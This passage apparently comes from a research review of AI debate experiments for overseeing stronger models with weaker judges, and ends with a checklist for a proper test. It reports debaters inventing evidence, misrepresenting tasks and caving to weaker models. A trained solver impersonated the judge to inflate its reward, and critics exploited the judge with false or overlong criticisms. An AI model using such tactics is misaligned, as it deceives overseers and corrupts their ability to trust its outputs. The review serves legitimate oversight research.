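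The experiments used RealMistake, a benchmark in which a model must decide whether another model's answer contains an error. The tasks covered mathematics problems, fact-checking and questions that may have no answer. Chen, Niu and colleagues tested six pairs of models and scored them by

$$F_2 \;=\; \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

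Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that the system reports. The score gives more weight to recall, so a system with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.54, while one with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8 scores 0.71.

A judge that always sided with whichever model in a pair was right would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone. Competitive debate did not achieve this, and on four of the six pairs its average score was 14 to 45 points below that of the better single model. Debaters misrepresented the task requirements, invented evidence and made overconfident claims. When the prompts asked for consensus instead, debaters repeated each other, and stronger models gave up correct judgements to agree with weaker ones.

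In the collaborative version, debaters were asked to supply missing evidence, accept sound points, look for faults in their own claims and state how confident they were. Their quotations were also checked against the source. This was the only form of debate that beat the better single model on average. Because it combined several changes, the result does not show how much of the gain came from removing competition.

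The experiment also does not show that the competitive debaters had reached a babbling equilibrium. They followed prompts and did not learn over repeated rounds, so training might change their misleading behaviour.

Elasky and colleagues found a condition that fits the cheap-talk explanation. They tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming and visual logic problems. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. On three pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's score, which averages its accuracy on correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. Most of the improvement came from wrong answers, which the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

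On those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. Debate did not help on the other two, where the critic was about as good as the judge and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and each pairing met both conditions or neither, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

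Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further turns made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues did not train the debaters, so the result does not show whether rebuttals would help during training.

### Experiments that train the debaters

The training run by Kenton and colleagues comes closest to testing which strategies the players settle on. They used competition mathematics problems, whose final answers a program could check, but did not use these checks in the reward. One debater, Alice, solved a problem, the other, Bob, criticised her solution, and a weaker model with fixed weights judged whether Alice was right. In a comparison run, the judge scored Alice's solutions without hearing from Bob.

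Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice learnt to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and 30% of the way through training these appeared in about 90% of solutions. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, accuracy rose more slowly but stayed near its peak.

Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when training used the correct answers as the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without known answers would not know when to stop training.

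To check whether play had settled, Kenton and colleagues matched each version of Alice and Bob with opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Alice improved over roughly the first 40% of training and Bob over the first 25%. After that, the researchers found no clear improvement or cycling. But the versions they compared were only 5% of the training run apart, so this test could miss a slower cycle.

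A plateau also doesn't prove low regret, because Bob may have stopped improving even though better criticisms existed. In a separate run, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob on the correct answers, and it learnt to classify Alice's solutions accurately. When they rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade. This result weakens the central claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, at least for this judge.

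Bob's behaviour shows how much the equilibrium depends on the rules. In early runs without word limits, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. In the matrix model, the limits remove texts that the judge rewards for the wrong reason, but they may also remove some honest explanations that need more space.

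Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and complained about ambiguous wording. A prompt that told Bob to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because confirming them earned less reward. When a prompt told Alice to give wrong answers, training still brought its accuracy back to about the same peak. These results support the model's assumption that payoffs, more than starting behaviour, determine where play ends up. However, a prompt is much easier to override than a goal that a language model has learnt.

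Kenton and colleagues do not require Bob to be honest, because users will see only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. By that standard, a test should measure the accuracy of Alice's answers, and correct verdicts matter only because they keep the rewards accurate.

A parallel training run by Wells and colleagues had a less reassuring result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with false criticisms. The judge's verdicts can therefore get worse even as the solver's answers improve.

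Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a cheaper substitute for training in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each question, an AI model wrote 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each one. A weaker judge scored every pair. The researchers then simulated a solver that draws *n* solutions at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If *r* is a solution's rank, with 50 the best, the probability of choosing it is

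$$\left(\frac{r}{50}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{50}\right)^n$$

With *n* = 10, the solver chooses the top solution about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. The critic selects among its criticisms in the same way, but looks for the lowest score. Increasing *n* strengthens the pressure to win without changing the model.

On some programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this, but a critic that selected its best criticisms did not improve the solver's accuracy significantly more than one that wrote a single criticism. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

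This seems to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that was not itself trained was no better than no critic. The amount of pressure may explain the difference. Over a long training run, a solver has time to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses, whereas choosing among ten solutions can exploit only weaknesses that already appear in the sample. Arcadia Alignment also says its pressure may have been too weak to reveal the benefit, and its main results cover only 28 questions.

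None of these experiments used human debaters with AI assistants, so they did not test Chen and colleagues' claim that an assisted human is equivalent to an AI player. Carro and colleagues included people only as judges, on panels with two AI models. A test of that claim would have to record both the assistant's suggestions and the human's final texts, to show whether regret came from bad advice or from rejecting good advice.

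### A checklist for a proper test

Arcadia Alignment's method already produces most of what a direct test needs, because it records the judge's score for every solution and criticism in a finite set. A researcher could let debaters play repeatedly on such a set and calculate their regret exactly. The test should meet four conditions:

1. **A fixed stage game.** Keep the judge, questions and prompts the same throughout. Give each debater a closed list of options, such as 50 arguments that include honest cases and the most persuasive false ones available. Have the judge score all 2,500 pairs for each question in advance.
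2. **Many rounds.** Let both debaters learn from earlier rounds. With 50 options, the earlier formula gives about 1,600 rounds for a regret of 0.05 per round, with constants set to 1. Repeat the whole run with different amounts of noise and change nothing else.
3. **Logged regret.** Record external and swap regret for both debaters after every round. Run exponential weights on the same payoff matrix, so that a language model's regret has something to be compared with. Match late versions of each debater against much earlier ones to detect cycles.
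4. **Known answers.** Choose questions with answers that a program or expert can verify, and keep those answers out of the rewards. Report the accuracy of the debaters' answers and of the judge's verdicts separately from win rates. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points with 80% probability takes about 400 questions per condition.
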